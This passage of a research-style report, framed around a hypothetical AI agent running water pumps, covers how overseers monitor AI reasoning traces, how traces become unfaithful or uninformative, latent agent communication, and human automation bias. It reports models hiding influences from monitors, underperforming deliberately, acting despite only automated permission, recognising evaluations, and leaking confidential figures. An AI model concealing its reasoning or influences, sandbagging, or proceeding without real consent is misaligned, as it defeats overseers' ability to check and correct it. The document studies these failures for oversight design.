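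For the pumps, using a slower model that writes more might be only a small drawback, because the agent has five minutes between decisions and the model would still finish in time. An agent that had to respond within a second couldn't use that model.

Another way to get more text is to question the model afterwards. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions once they had finished a task, such as whether they had done "something sketchy". This improved monitorability, especially for models that had reasoned only briefly the first time. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's answer and not the new reasoning behind it. These preliminary results suggest that a utility could save the agent's context and question it only about flagged commands, though the agent's direct answer would be weaker evidence than its reasoning.

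### A newer model with shorter traces

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and tested it on the same suite, with a few added environments. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), monitors that could read the trace still did substantially better than those that saw only its actions. But Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its scores were lower at most trace lengths when the monitor read only the reasoning, and at most output lengths when the monitor read everything.

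Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. Its traces were shorter, more often empty or nearly empty, and more likely to leave out the evidence a monitor needed. In several environments the gap largely closed once OpenAI compared traces of equal length. It remained in a test of destructive actions and in a test of health questions. In the health test, a patient's stated opinion measurably shifted Astra's answers, but the rationale in its trace looked independent of that opinion. Similarly, a pump agent could slow pump 12 because of a manager's note about energy costs but write only about the reservoir in its trace.

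Astra scored higher than Sol with the actions-only monitor, partly because its final answers in two environments were more open about what had influenced them. In another environment, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and the monitor caught Astra more often because it hid them less well, so its higher score there did not come from better intentions.

Astra can also do far more than earlier models with its reasoning switched off. This concerns OpenAI because, when a model doesn't need to write anything down, a monitor has only its actions to check.

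Actions alone may be enough to identify the worst cases. OpenAI found that many highly destructive actions are incriminating even without a reasoning trace. Subtler misconduct, with deliberate underperformance as the main example, is harder to tell from an honest mistake. Nobody would need to see the pump agent's reasoning to raise the alarm if it suddenly stopped all 40 pumps. But if it ran several of them slightly too slowly all afternoon, the commands alone would not show whether it had a poor demand forecast or was underperforming on purpose.

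The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Astra on simulated hacking challenges. Astra often asked the user for permission to take certain actions. In some runs it received only an automated message in reply and went ahead anyway, and in some of those its trace showed that it had recognised the message as automated. A reviewer who saw only the actions might have concluded that Astra had mistaken the message for consent.

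### Incomplete and unfaithful traces

A trace is faithful if it accurately reflects the computation behind the model's answer. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), explains that a trace can fail to inform a monitor in two ways. It can lack the relevant information, which is a failure of faithfulness, or contain it in a form the monitor can't interpret, which is a failure of legibility.

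A trace can be useful without being complete. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that multiplies two long numbers without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor that can supply this fact can still follow the working. Likewise, the pump agent doesn't need to write that 92% is nearly full. An omission matters only when the monitor can't fill it in, as with the note about energy costs.

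In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) had a language model rate traces for legibility, meaning whether a person can follow the reasoning, and for coverage, meaning whether the trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to produce the same output. Several leading models scored highly on difficult benchmarks. But coverage doesn't guarantee faithfulness. The health answers with independent-looking rationales could do well on both ratings, because a person could follow the rationale to the same answer without learning about the patient's opinion. Emmons and colleagues also caution that their method measures how monitorable models are by default and doesn't replace tests of models that try to evade a monitor.

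Training can make traces less informative in several ways. If a developer limits or penalises length, the model learns to write less. Rewarding good answers can also affect the trace, since a model may learn to avoid lines of reasoning that tend to end in low-scoring answers. Grading the trace itself affects it most directly. Suppose the utility's supplier penalised every trace that mentioned ignoring an alarm. The agent could avoid the penalty by heeding alarms or by ignoring them without saying so, and the grader would reward both equally.

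Guan and colleagues write that OpenAI tries to avoid putting this kind of strong pressure on traces. OpenAI is also fairly confident that no significant direct grading affected Astra's traces, so its monitorability probably declined for another reason. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found that earlier models could rarely shape their own traces on request. Astra is significantly better at this.

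Developers can also train models to be easier to monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), extra training raised the share of cases that a monitor detected on one coding test from 1.4% to 37.4%, so the monitor still missed more than six in ten. Gains elsewhere were smaller. On a set of difficult science questions, monitorability rose from 3.48 to 3.65 on a four-point scale. On Scruples, the share of traces with the relevant content rose from 15% to 19%, a change within the margin of error.

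### Unsettled measurements

Researchers disagree about what monitorability is. OpenAI treats it as a joint property of the agent and the monitor, whereas *Monitorability as a Free Gift* treats it as a property of the agent, independent of how capable the monitor is. A low score could therefore mean that a model wrote an uninformative trace or that a weak monitor misread a good one, and these problems would need different remedies.

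Intervention tests also have statistical problems. Suppose a model chooses a certain wrong answer in 6 of 30 runs (20%) without a hint and in 15 of 30 (50%) with one. The hint then accounts for about 60% of the wrong answers in the hinted runs (0.3 ÷ 0.5), but nobody can tell which ones. And if the true effect is zero, chance alone will make the hint appear to raise the rate about half the time.

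OpenAI's original method kept every question on which the hint appeared to work, including those where the effect was just noise. Guan and colleagues replaced it with a stricter procedure, which uses 18 of the 30 runs to decide whether the effect is large enough to count and the other 12 to measure monitorability. Using the same runs for both steps would exaggerate the effects, because questions are picked for showing large ones.

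The correction overturned one result from a test of deliberate underperformance, in which monitorability had appeared to fall late in a training run. Under the new procedure, too few questions passed after about step 600 for OpenAI to report a score. The earlier fall had come from noise, because the model had mostly stopped underperforming in response to the hint. The test therefore provides no evidence about monitorability in the later part of training.

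The answers used to grade monitors can also be debatable. One of the Astra tests checked whether the agent had obtained a user's confirmation before acting. When OpenAI reviewed the monitor's misses by hand, it found that most were disagreements between the monitor and the grader. In some cases the approval came in a later message that the reasoning-only monitor couldn't see. Tests built around "impossible" tasks have a similar weakness, because an agent may find an honest solution that the designers overlooked. A monitor that correctly reported no cheating would then be marked wrong.

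It's also unclear how much the hint tests show about catching harm, because they mainly measure how well a model acknowledges what influenced it. Outcome-property tests are closer to the problem a utility faces, but a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41% of samples at one high reasoning setting, compared with 28% for the older GPT-5.5.

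None of these agents ran a plant, which is the largest uncertainty for a water utility. Most of the tasks involve software, mathematics or answering questions, and the monitors are language models. The results are a good reason to keep the pump agent's traces and have a monitor read them. But the utility can't use the results to predict what fraction of bad setpoints the monitor would catch, or whether a shift supervisor reading the same traces would do better or worse.

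### What the airline scores left out

Reading logs can also correct a false impression of how well an agent works. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined logs from τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an AI agent handles a simulated customer's requests by looking up bookings and making changes while following the airline's policy. They used a strict score, the share of tasks an agent would get right five times out of five.

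The researchers began with tasks that almost every agent failed and those where the more capable agents did relatively badly. Two language models read the instructions, the log, the agent's submission and the official answer, and judged whether the agent should have passed without being told whether it had. The researchers checked each suspect task by hand.

Half of the 50 tasks were flawed. Nine had official answers that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing these tasks raised the average score of the 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies that the models averaged only about 1.6% on the flawed tasks. Those tasks were nearly impossible to pass as written.

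Because this search started from failures, it was better suited to finding errors that lower scores than errors that raise them. Still, an earlier group of researchers had independently found many of the same flaws, which makes the result more credible.

The logs also showed differences between agents that an airline would have missed by comparing only their overall scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushed for something the policy forbade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade.

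A water utility could make the same mistake by judging its agent only on whether the reservoir was full at the end of each day. One agent might keep the level steady while another nearly emptied the reservoir every afternoon and refilled it by midnight. Readings taken throughout the day would reveal the difference, just as the full sequence of instructions, actions and results revealed much of what Kirgis and colleagues found.

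### When agents stop using words

Everything described so far depends on having text to read, which latent communication eliminates. Normally, a language model uses its internal state to compute a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, picks a token, and repeats. The receiving model then converts those tokens back into numbers. In latent communication, the first model passes its internal state directly to the second, skipping both conversions.

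Exchanging internal states directly lets models skip the conversion to text and back, which takes time and may discard information. According to *Beyond tokens*, a single token carries at most about 15 to 17 bits, whereas the internal state behind it can hold more than 40,000. That state can reflect the alternatives the model considered and how uncertain it was. These figures measure only capacity, however, and much of what the state holds may be useless to the receiver.

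In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the idea with two agents. The first planned a simulated household task, and the second tried to carry out the plan within 20 steps. The first agent sent one internal state for each token of its plan, and the second had been trained to interpret these states. The table gives the percentage of tasks that two small models completed, for both the kinds of task they had trained on and unfamiliar kinds.

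| What the acting agent received | Qwen 7B, familiar | Qwen 7B, unfamiliar | Llama 8B, familiar | Llama 8B, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal states | 70.5 | 65.4 | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| The plan as text | 64.3 | 62.4 | 62.9 | 60.8 |
| Internal states from a different task | 61.4 | 61.9 | 65.0 | 63.4 |
| Nothing | 62.1 | 62.2 | 63.6 | 58.4 |
| Comparison: model fine-tuned on written plans | 67.1 | 64.9 | 69.4 | 70.8 |

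Communicating through internal states scored 3 to 10 percentage points higher than giving the same plan in text. But Du and colleagues had designed the system around internal states, so the fine-tuned model in the last row is arguably a fairer comparison. Against that model, the advantage shrinks to between 0.1 and 3.3 points. On a set of mathematics problems, the fine-tuned model scored higher overall (38.4% to 36.9%), although communicating through internal states did slightly better on the hardest problems.

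The gain in speed was much larger. Du and colleagues trained the sender to compress its message to as few as eight internal states, which cut communication time by a factor of up to 24 while success rates stayed competitive. *Beyond tokens*, a survey of 18 methods, lists other large gains. One method produced the first token of a reply up to 4.7 times sooner. According to the survey, these figures should not be ranked, because the experiments used different models, hardware and baselines.

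Sending internal states saves time only if

time saved > setup + (message size ÷ bandwidth) + alignment + insertion

where alignment means adapting the states to the receiving model. Suppose the text would take two seconds to write and reread, and the internal states come to 500 megabytes. Over a link of one gigabit per second, the transfer alone would take four seconds, so text would be faster. Inside a data centre with a link a hundred times as fast, it would take 0.04 seconds. For pump decisions five minutes apart, neither figure matters much, and the utility would be giving up a readable record to save time it doesn't need.

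According to the survey, states that are outdated, malicious or left over from another session can influence a model's later output without leaving a readable trace.

A program can sometimes turn the states back into text. In the uncompressed version of Du and colleagues' system, the sender used each state to choose its next token, so a program with a copy of the sender's final layer could recover most of the plan. This method does not work on the compressed version, because the sender feeds each state back into itself without choosing a token. Training rewards states that help the receiver, whether or not they correspond to sensible words.

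Du and colleagues instead checked whether the receiver was using the messages. Swapping in states from a different task lowered success in all four columns of the table, so the content mattered. This kind of test can show that a message influenced an agent, but not what the message meant. Even an accurate translation might leave something out. The acting agent did worse when it received the plan in words, which could be because the text lacked information or because the agent was unused to receiving text.

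*Beyond tokens* suggests a compromise for systems that need auditing: send a short readable message with the internal states and link the two cryptographically. The survey cites evidence that checking only the text can miss tampering with the states, while an integrity check can detect changes made in transit. Neither check establishes that the message and the states agree. For example, a planning agent could send the pump agent "keep the reservoir above 60%" with states that led the pump agent to let the level fall to 40%, and the cryptographic link would still be valid.

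## Experiments with people who check AI systems

People who read an AI agent's trace miss many of its errors, though they can at least check text, unlike the internal states in latent communication. In the most direct study of this problem, a better layout seemed to make readers faster and more confident but hardly more accurate.

### Three studies of readable traces

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies run at Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, an AI agent that browses the web and runs code for its user. Its trace contains a plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

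In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in whenever they liked. In the completed attempts, the person and agent together got one of nine pizza orders wrong, five of ten recipe searches, and ten of twelve calculations of the savings from annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated one. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

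One participant added garlic puffs and fries to the pizza order. The log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. Logging a pump's measured speed guards against the same mistake.

Participants found the trace long and repetitive. Many focused on the final answer, or looked further only when something in it seemed unlikely. One noticed that the agent wasn't on the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

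The second study tested three shorter summaries of finished tasks, with the full trace available beside them. Participants had to decide whether the agent's answer was correct.

| Summary | What it showed | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions in order | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | A short written account linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
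| Specification | A checklist of the task's requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Each summary had its own three tasks, so the tasks may account for some of the difference. The explanations people gave still suggest why the flowchart did worst. Half the participants accepted at least one wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Similarly, an operator who checks only the logic will approve slowing a pump on the grounds that the reservoir is nearly full, even when it is really at 62%.

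For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues put the checklist and the assumptions into the full trace and linked each item to the evidence for it. A green tick marked a requirement as met, a yellow question mark as unknown and a red cross as contradicted. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace, with about five minutes per answer. Half the answers were wrong.

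| Measure | Ordinary trace | Redesigned interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Average confidence when people missed an error | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People gave 35 correct verdicts out of 48 with the ordinary trace and 37 with the other interface. The published averages also imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the two extra correct verdicts came from accepting right answers that people using the ordinary trace had rejected.

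The 41-second saving on caught errors is uncertain, because its 95% confidence interval includes zero. The interval for the rise in confidence about missed errors only just excludes zero. If that rise is real, it is worrying, because people using the redesigned interface were more confident when they missed an error (4.8) than when they caught one (4.2). A supervisor who rechecked only the verdicts that readers felt unsure about would therefore tend to recheck the wrong ones.

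The ticks may have contributed to this result. The researchers added them by hand, based on the agent's account, so a requirement got a green tick even if the agent wrongly reported that it was met. Participants could also use a browser, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces.

The study was too small to rule out a useful improvement. With 24 wrong answers per interface, and assuming the verdicts were independent, the catch rate would have had to rise from 54% to about 88% for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain. Both interfaces were readable layouts of a trace, so the study can't show how either would compare with a machine log.

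Readers took almost four minutes per answer and caught 54% of the errors. At that pace, one reader could check 15 or 16 of the 480 pump decisions made in an hour. A pump command is simpler than a web search, but the earlier assumption of 60% for a reader's understanding at 30 seconds per entry now looks rather high.

### Checking one step at a time

Another approach is to make people work through the AI's intermediate steps before they judge its conclusion. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 233 people who checked factual claims with an AI's help. One claim was that the General Agreement on Trade in Services is a treaty, that its purpose was to extend the trading system to services, and that every member of the World Trade Organization is a party to it. In the multi-step version, people judged each part against documents the AI had retrieved,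 while in the one-step version they judged the whole claim at once.

The multi-step version did not improve accuracy overall. It helped when the AI's advice was misleading, particularly for people who paid close attention to the intermediate steps. But it also made people rely less on the AI, so they could also reject good advice. Whether this is a good trade depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose that checking in steps leads people to reject 30 more of every 100 wrong recommendations, but also 2 more of every 100 right ones. If 10 of 10,000 recommended commands were wrong, the utility would reject three more wrong commands and about 200 more right ones.

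He and colleagues also asked some participants to reflect on how useful each document was. This made the results worse, and the researchers suspect that it demanded too much mental effort. Margondai and Mouloua (2026), in *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, offer a mathematical version of this idea, in which a person's sense of control tends to grow or shrink at the rate

μ(I) = μ₀ − βI − γI²

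where I is the amount of information and the other terms are positive constants. A little explanation leaves the rate positive, but beyond some point more detail makes it negative and the person eventually stops engaging. With μ₀ = 6 and β = γ = 1, that point is I = 2. Margondai and Mouloua tested the model only in simulations, so nobody knows where the point would lie for a shift supervisor, or whether there is one.

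### When the AI is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured it by asking 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

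| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that the very experienced group of radiologists averaged more than 15 years in the job, and that the system displayed a heatmap over the image as the result of its supposed analysis. The wrong suggestions therefore came with something that looked like evidence, although the experiment doesn't show whether the heatmap made the radiologists' readings less accurate.

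These figures probably overstate the harm in ordinary use. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) notes that the AI was simulated, that it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings. The table also compares accuracy after wrong advice with accuracy after right advice. Unaided accuracy might lie between the two, in which case part of the gap would be the benefit of right advice rather than the harm of wrong advice.

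People can also rely too much on an AI when it flags nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to flag, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it suggests a risk for a utility whose monitor flags suspect pump commands. The operator may look less carefully at everything the monitor doesn't flag, and so be more likely to miss the problems it misses.

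Other studies are more encouraging. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers' "unremarkable" ratings fell from 19 of 30 to 7 of 30. Very experienced readers gave 19 such ratings out of 30 either way. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, when the first opinion was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the correct decision if that opinion came from an AI rather than a person. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms.

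The benefit of good advice can easily outweigh the harm from bad advice. Sánchez reports a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women in which AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per thousand and cut the reading workload by 44%. But in a trial with 50 physicians and written cases, access to GPT-4 barely changed their diagnostic scores (76% with it, 74% without), though the model alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that people benefit most when they can check the AI with little effort, as when it marks a spot on an image. Checking a fluently written diagnosis takes almost as much work as making one. This is a hypothesis, but it is a reason for pump records to put a claim next to the instrument reading that could disprove it.

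Training doesn't seem to be a complete remedy. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy. Those who received deliberately wrong advice still reasoned less accurately than those who didn't. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether it matters if people make a judgment before or after seeing an AI's advice. In their experiment, 150 people judged from witness testimony whether defendants were guilty, either before or after a supposed AI gave its view. In the case where the AI was wrong, 66% of those who judged first were right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen the AI's view. But after those who judged first saw the wrong advice and could revise their verdict, only 43%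 of them were right. The corresponding figure for those who saw the advice first was 34%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Seeing the AI's view first helped in the two cases where the AI was right. Of the people who saw it first, 63% judged both cases correctly, compared with 35% of those who judged alone. In a second experiment, with 260 people and clearer testimony, judgements were again less accurate after wrong advice. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who had seen the AI wrongly suggest guilt rated innocent-looking defendants at 28 on average, compared with 18 for people who judged first.

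A utility could record the operator's own judgement of a flagged command before showing the agent's reason, and then record the final decision. If the two differ, a second person could review the command. The first judgement is useful only if the utility keeps it, because most of its advantage disappeared once people saw the wrong advice.

### A simulated chemical plant

Like the radiologists, control-room operators make many similar judgements with a system that is usually right. But operators get another chance to notice a mistake, because a wrongly slowed pump eventually makes the reservoir level fall, whereas an X-ray doesn't change while someone looks at it. However, the radiologists had to enter an answer for every image, while the pump agent's commands take effect unless somebody intervenes, so an inattentive operator approves them by default. Automation bias probably occurs in control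 rooms, but its size there can't be predicted from the mammography percentages.

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) used a setting closer to critical infrastructure, a simulated formaldehyde plant. Its 92 volunteers were mostly chemical engineering students, with an average age of 25, in four groups of 23. The first group had paper procedures and unfiltered alarms. The second had alarms ranked by priority, the third also had procedures on screen, and the fourth also had AI decision support.

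*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes a formaldehyde simulator with an AI panel that detected faults early and gave their likely consequences and a shortened recovery procedure. The panel also gave the root cause before the alarm sounded, and operators had to acknowledge a suggestion before following it.

All groups faced three failures. In the simplest, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed and the operator had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. In the next, the main nitrogen supply failed and the backup started slowly. In the hardest, a temperature control failed amid a flood of alarms, and for 18 minutes the operator had to keep the reactor from overheating. The table gives the main statistically significant differences among the 87 people in the analysis.

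| Added help | Pressure control fails | Nitrogen supply fails | Temperature control fails, alarm flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms ranked by priority | Fewer alarms | None | Fewer errors, longer before overheating, less exact adjustments |
| Procedures on screen | Faster response | Fewer poor performances, but also fewer of the best | Fewer alarms acknowledged |
| AI decision support | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms | Faster reaction and recovery, more exact adjustments, better outcomes | More alarms acknowledged |

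People with AI support clearly reacted faster in the two easier scenarios. Some of that gain probably came from the way the researchers measured it, because they timed reactions from the start of the fault and the AI gave its users earlier notice. The failure rate did not differ significantly between the third and fourth groups in any of the three scenarios.

In the alarm flood, the AI significantly affected only how many alarms people acknowledged. Even that result could be a fluke, because each comparison between groups involved about 30 statistical tests, and one or two would be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Ranking the alarms seems to have had more effect when there were many of them. For the pumps, this suggests that reducing the number of entries that need attention may help more in an emergency than explaining each one. But the experiment varied how much help people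 had and did not compare good advice with bad, so it provides little evidence about automation bias.

Amazu and colleagues also wanted to predict which operators would fail. Eye trackers and electrode caps are impractical on an ordinary shift, so the team used measures from the simulator's logs, such as reaction time, alarms silenced and screens opened. In an earlier study they cite, at a Halden facility resembling a process control room, programs classified mental workload from speech, alarms and operators' actions. They were right 61% of the time for crews and about 72% for single operators. Plants already store operators' manual actions in audit trails but, according to Amazu and colleagues, rarely analyse them. A water utility could use its own logs to check whether anyone opens the pump records and whether people open fewer late in a shift.

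*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* describes an experiment that researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory ran in a replica of a grid control room. They studied software that advises operators about contingencies, such as the loss of a line. The participants had substantial expertise in this work, but they worked alone instead of in the usual teams because of COVID restrictions.

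None of these experiments directly compares a readable interface with a machine-only one for an AI system that runs infrastructure. They vary the layout of a trace, the amount of help or the quality of the advice, so they can't substitute for that comparison. Someone may have run such a trial.

### A trial for the forty pumps

A direct trial could use a simulator of the 40 pumps and assign operators at random to three kinds of record.

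| Group | What the operator reads about pump 12 at five past two |
|---|---|
| Machine record | Device 12, write one register, register 1, 450 to 425, with the drive's manual at hand |
| Labelled record | Pump 12, speed setpoint, 45.0 to 42.5 Hz, accepted |
| Labelled record with reason | The same, plus "The reservoir is nearly full and demand usually falls after two o'clock" |

Everything else would be the same, including the commands, the plant screens with levels and flows, the alarms, and the operator's ability to reverse a command. The first two groups would then have the same information in different forms, and the third would show what the agent's reason adds.

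Each operator would work three two-hour sessions, during which the agent would make 2,880 decisions, 12 of them harmful. The harmful decisions might include responses to a stuck level sensor, speeds that are within limits but wrong, and small reductions across several pumps that slowly drain one reservoir. An automated monitor would flag 40 entries an hour, or 240 in all, including nine of the 12 harmful ones. Operators would have 90 seconds for each flagged entry, and the three unflagged harmful decisions would test whether they still check entries the monitor hasn't flagged.

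The fault rate in the trial, one in 240 decisions, needs to be low because people tend to miss more targets when targets are uncommon, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* notes that computer aids for mammography reduce this effect when they are accurate but lead to more missed cancers when they are not. If a quarter of the commands were faulty, operators would soon expect faults, and all three records would look more effective than they are.

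Experimenters need to choose the agent's stated reasons as carefully as the faults. Some reasons would expose the mistake, for example by citing Sunday's demand forecast on a Tuesday. Others would hide it, for example if a stuck sensor led the agent to write that the reservoir was nearly full. Suppose operators catch 80% of faults with a revealing reason and 40% with a misleading one. The overall rate would be 60% with an even mix, 72% if four in five reasons were revealing, and 48% if only one in five were. The experimenters could therefore get a result anywhere from 40% to 80% by choosing the mix. They should base the mix on the agent's real mistakes in earlier testing and report the two rates separately.

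The main outcome would be the share of harmful commands that the operator reverses before the reservoir reaches its low-level limit, which the simulator can score without human judgement. The researchers should also count how many good commands people reverse, since someone who reverses every command will catch every fault. Detection time, workload ratings and confidence in each decision would be useful secondary measures. Confidence is especially relevant because Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found overconfidence.

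The number of operators depends on the smallest improvement worth detecting. To compare catch rates p₁ and p₂, each group needs about

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

independent faults. Suppose the utility wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 65%, so z₂ is 0.84. There are two planned comparisons, labelled against machine record and reason against no reason. Splitting the usual 5% risk of a false positive between them makes z₁ 2.24. The formula then gives 9.49 × 0.4775 ÷ 0.0225, or 202 faults per group.

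One operator's results on twelve faults aren't independent, because a careful person will tend to catch more of them. If the correlation between an operator's results is 0.1, the number of faults needed grows by a factor of 1 + 11 × 0.1 = 2.1, to 424 per group, which requires 36 operators. To allow for one in ten dropping out, the trial should recruit 40 per group, 120 in total. Detecting a rise from 50% to only 60% would take 82 operators per group before dropouts. Few water utilities employ that many, so several would have to take part, or the researchers would have to use students and accept a less convincing result.

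Six hours may also be too short, because people's habits change. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 examined how people adapt to it. They propose keeping some people on the new system throughout and others off it, while the rest start or stop at staggered times. This lets researchers compare, on the same day, people with different histories of using the system.

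Suppose that after three months, operators who have always had only labelled records catch 50% of the faults. Those who see the agent's reasons for the first time that day catch 65%, those who have had the reasons all along catch 55%, and those who have just lost them catch 45%. The immediate effect of the reasons is a gain of 15 points, but habituation reduces it by 10, leaving a lasting gain of 5. Operators who have just lost the reasons do 5 points worse than those who never had them, which would matter if the agent's explanations stopped working.

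## What records showed after failures

Investigations of real failures show how people use records when something goes wrong, although they lack the controls of a trial. Two blackouts and an attack by AI agents on a software company left unusually detailed evidence. The investigations of these cases are useful for finding out which records people needed and didn't have. They can't show how often a good record prevents an accident, because blackouts that operators avert don't get investigated in this much detail. The attack also didn't involve infrastructure control, since the agents were taking a hacking test.

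### Ohio, August 2003

On 14 August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. It began in northern Ohio, on the network of the utility FirstEnergy. The *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), by a joint task force of the two governments, describes how FirstEnergy's alarm and logging software stopped working shortly after 14:14.

The operators' screens still displayed readings, though some took up to 59 seconds to refresh. The operators no longer got the sound and flashing text that alerted them to problems. Between 15:05 and 15:42, three major lines sagged into trees and tripped without setting off an alarm. Neighbouring utilities and power plants phoned to ask about odd readings, but the operators saw no alarms and at first didn't believe that anything serious was wrong on their own network. They realised only at about 15:42 that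 the alarms had failed.

FirstEnergy's computer support staff had known about the computer trouble for an hour. The main alarm server failed at 14:41 and its backup at 14:54, and an automatic page alerted them. They restarted the servers by 15:08, but the alarms still didn't work, and the staff didn't ask the operators about them. The regional coordinator, MISO, was little help because an analyst there had switched off the automatic runs of a program that estimates the state of the grid to fix a bad input, and forgot to switch them back on.

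The task force published its interim findings after three months and its final report after almost eight. Investigators spent much of that time working through thousands of items to establish the order of events, because the clocks on many of the region's data recorders disagreed. They recommended synchronised recorders. They also had the control rooms' telephone recordings, which were very easy to understand. These were little use for timing a line trip, but they showed what the operators had heard and when.

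### Twenty-four seconds in Spain

Continental Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, describes it on its page *28 April 2025 Blackout* as the continent's most severe blackout in over 20 years. ENTSO-E set up a panel of 49 experts, which published a factual report in October 2025 and a final report in March 2026, almost 11 months after the blackout.

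The collapse took less than half a minute. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a press briefing, puts the first major loss of generation, 355 megawatts in Granada, at 12:32:57. Badajoz lost another 727 megawatts at 12:33:16, and five provinces together lost 928 megawatts a second later. By 12:33:21 all the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. Each loss pushed the voltage higher, which made more generators disconnect.

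Operators had seen the first significant voltage swings much earlier, at about 10:30. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) counts more than a hundred manual switching actions in response that morning, many of them on shunt reactors, which lower the voltage. At 12:32 operators had about 58% of the reactors' capacity connected, and they didn't have time to connect the rest by hand.

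Less is known about what advice the operators got from their software. EPRI, a US research institute, reviewed the public reports up to October 2025 and found no account of which decision-support tools the Spanish control room had or how well they worked. Such tools typically run every five or ten minutes. If operators had spread a hundred actions evenly over four hours, they would have changed the grid about twice between runs of a five-minute tool, so its advice would often have been out of date.

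The panel also lacked some basic recordings. *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026), an article on the energy-market site WattClarity, quotes the panel as saying that it could not determine why some generators had tripped before the blackout. The owners all said they could not help because they had no fault recordings. According to pv magazine, even the distribution companies had no data on the actual output of installations below one megawatt, mostly rooftop solar. Two inverter manufacturers volunteered aggregate figures.

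Timing was a problem again, more than two decades after the task force's recommendation. The panel wrote that many events happened within a very short time and that some of the data lacked timestamps accurate enough to put the events in order. If a recorder in Badajoz had run two seconds fast, the 12:33:16 trip would have appeared to come after the wave of disconnections that followed it, and a possible cause would have looked like a consequence.

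Obtaining the recordings that did exist also took time. The panel had significant difficulty getting good data from several Spanish distributors and generating companies, which delayed its original timetable, according to talk slides published by ESIG, a grid engineering group.

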